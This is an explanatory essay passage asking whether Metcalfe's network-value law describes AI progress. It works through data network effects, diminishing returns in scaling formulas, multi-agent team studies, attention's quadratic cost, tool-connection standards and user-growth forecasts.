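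The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning that improves a product only for the user who supplied the data from learning that also improves it for other users. Only the second kind creates a network effect. For example, a thermostat that learns when one family gets up becomes more useful only to that family, while a speech recogniser that learns from one person's corrections may become better for everybody. Hagiu and Wright also stress that the value of additional data can fall quickly. A thermostat needs only a few days to learn a household's habits, so a company with years of such data has little advantage over a new competitor.

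Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, doubted that the loop was very strong. He argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2018) that data has diminishing returns, like other inputs. His best example was the ImageNet test, where error rates fell sharply over several years although the training pictures stayed the same, so better methods and hardware must have produced the gain. Google had an interest in this conclusion, since critics claimed that its data kept competitors out. But his argument is consistent with the scaling experiments, in which more data always helped, though each doubling helped less than the one before.

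Evidence from business forecasting is similar. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, by Bajari and colleagues, examines Amazon's forecasts of demand for its products. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon collected a longer sales history for it, with diminishing returns. Adding more products to a category, which can be compared to adding members to a network, mostly made no difference.

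Under Metcalfe's Law, doubling the number of users quadruples a network's value, whereas doubling the training data gives diminishing returns. With the data exponent of 0.28 from Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, each doubling multiplies the data-limited part of the loss by 2<sup>−0.28</sup> ≈ 0.82, which removes about 18% of it. If that part starts at 100, the first four doublings remove 17.6, 14.5, 12.0 and 9.9, and no number of doublings can remove more than 100 in total.

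However, a product's total value depends on its number of users as well as its error. Suppose that a perfect product would be worth $100 a year to each user, but a lack of data currently halves that value. If users and data double, and the lost value shrinks in proportion to the error, the product becomes worth about $59 to each user instead of $50, and its total value rises 2.35-fold. After ten doublings, little error is left to remove, and the next doubling multiplies the total value by only 2.03. In this example, the data network effect at first makes total value grow slightly faster than under Sarnoff's Law, but the growth then approaches that law's rate.

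The loop would sustain itself only if each 1% fall in error attracted about 3.6% more users, because 1% more users supply 1% more data, which lowers the data-limited error by 0.28%. This might happen where a small improvement makes a product usable for the first time, or where customers all switch to whichever product is slightly better. It is unlikely to continue once most potential customers have joined.

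Large language models get most of their training text from sources other than their users, although this could change as developers use up the supply of public text. If 100 million people each wrote 200 tokens a day, a developer would collect 7.3 trillion tokens a year, about half the estimated training set of Llama 3.1-405B. Much of this text would be private or repetitive. A few thousand expert corrections in a field where the model is weak might improve it more than millions of ordinary requests. A count of users wouldn't reflect this difference because, like Metcalfe's Law, it treats all contributions as equal.

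### Agents that work together

The members of the network could also be AI agents. Ten agents have 45 possible pairs and twenty have 190, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. The group's ability may not grow as fast, because every message between agents takes time and compute to write and read. Fred Brooks used the same count of pairs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to argue against adding programmers to a late software project, because the work of coordinating them grows with the number of pairs.

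More agents can help even without communicating, because they make more attempts. Suppose that each agent has an independent 10% chance of solving a problem and a program can recognise a correct solution. One agent succeeds 10% of the time, ten succeed 65% of the time, twenty 88% and forty 98.5%, so each added agent raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Real agents do worse, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

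Measurements of actual teams of AI agents don't show a square law either. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Yubin Kim and colleagues, compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

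The number of reasoning turns did grow nearly with the square of the number of agents. It rose with roughly the 1.7th power, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. An agent that uses most of its budget on messages has less left for the task.

Chen Qian and colleagues had tried much larger groups, of more than a thousand agents, in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*. The quality of the results followed an S-curve as the group grew. The early part of the curve could be mistaken for Metcalfe's Law, but the curve then levels off, while *n*<sup>2</sup> keeps growing. Better ways of organising agents may raise the ceiling, but quality would still depend on the task and the organisation as well as the number of agents, so a law based only on *n* would not describe it well.

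### Connections inside a model

The Transformer includes a calculation with the same form as Metcalfe's count. In a step called attention, the model compares each token in a text with all the tokens before it to determine which ones matter for the next prediction. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens about two million.

These comparisons take computation, and most of them are of little use. In a long contract, the meaning of "the tenant" may depend on one definition forty pages earlier and on almost nothing in between. Engineers therefore put a lot of effort into keeping the number of comparisons from growing with the square of the text's length, for example by letting some layers look only at nearby tokens. For each token, the attention weights on all the earlier tokens also add up to 1, so giving one of them more weight leaves less for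 the others, whereas under Metcalfe's Law a new connection adds value without taking any from the old ones.

The number of weights between a neural network's layers also grows with the square of the layers' width. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and doubling both numbers gives four million. But Hoffmann and colleagues' formula already takes this growth into account, because it measures a model's size by its number of weights. In the formula, the loss caused by limited size is inversely proportional to that number raised to the power 0.34. Doubling a model's width therefore quadruples its internal connections but removes only about 38% of that loss.

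### People who share tools and content

Metcalfe's Law fits best where AI products connect people to each other or to outside services. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter gains nothing directly from its other users, so in this respect the chatbot resembles Netflix more than Facebook. It becomes more like a network when colleagues can work in the same conversation, or when users can publish tools for each other.

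Standards can have a similar effect. Without a common way of connecting models to tools, 10 models and 100 tools need 1,000 connectors. If everyone follows a standard, such as the Model Context Protocol introduced by Anthropic, they need only 110, one for each model and each tool. Doubling both numbers raises the possible combinations from 1,000 to 4,000, but the connectors only from 110 to 220. This is close to the argument on Metcalfe's slide, where cost grows in proportion to a network's size and the number of possible connections grows with the square of its size.

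The combinations still aren't equally valuable. Most users need a calendar, a search engine and a few programs for their own work, and the thousandth tool may be useless to them. Once the most popular tools are available, value growing as *n* log *n* or more slowly is therefore more plausible than value growing as *n*<sup>2</sup>. But the early gains could be large and help an established product keep its users even when a competitor has a slightly better model.

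But growth of this kind isn't progress in machine learning. A company could double its users and add thousands of tools without changing the model, and its loss and scores on a fixed test without tools would stay the same. Another company could train a much more capable model and keep it private, with no network at all. Measuring progress by network value would show rapid improvement at the first company and none at the second.

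### A formula without dates

Even where a network value law holds, it does not include time. Under Metcalfe's formula, value quadruples every year if membership doubles every year, and stays constant if membership stays constant. How fast value grows depends entirely on how fast membership grows, which has to be forecast separately.

Metcalfe supplied such a forecast for Facebook in 2013, using an S-curve that he called the netoid:

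*n*(*t*) = *p* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*v*(*t* − *h*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the eventual number of users, *v* the speed of adoption and *h* the date at which half of them have joined. When Zhang, Liu and Xu fitted this curve in 2015, they predicted that Facebook would level off at 1.45 billion users. By 2020 Facebook had 2.8 billion, and a new fit put the ceiling at 3.03 billion. Under the square law, using 1.45 billion users instead of 2.8 billion makes the predicted value almost four times too low.

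Metcalfe also combined his law with Moore's. If the cost of a connection halves every two years, the critical mass *C*/*A* does too. This predicts when a network of a given size will become worth its cost, but the timing comes from Moore's Law. A version for machine learning could use the falling price of running a model to predict when a shared AI service becomes worth its cost to a group of a given size, but not how capable the model would be.

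On the five tests for a law, Metcalfe's Law has a clear mechanism, but counting pairs of users explains only how many connections are possible, not how much they are worth. Value has no agreed unit, and the exponent that fit best changed as Facebook grew. The number of human users has a clearer limit than most quantities in machine learning, because a network can't have more human users than there are people. The number of AI agents has no such limit, although someone has to pay to run them.

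A network value law could still affect the rate of progress indirectly, through revenue. If training runs keep getting 3.5 times as expensive each year, a developer whose revenue is proportional to its number of users needs 3.5 times as many users every year to keep up. If revenue were proportional to the square of that number, 1.9 times as many would be enough. But a company that started with a billion users and grew at that slower rate would reach the entire world population in a little over three years, after which its revenue could keep pace only if each user paid more.
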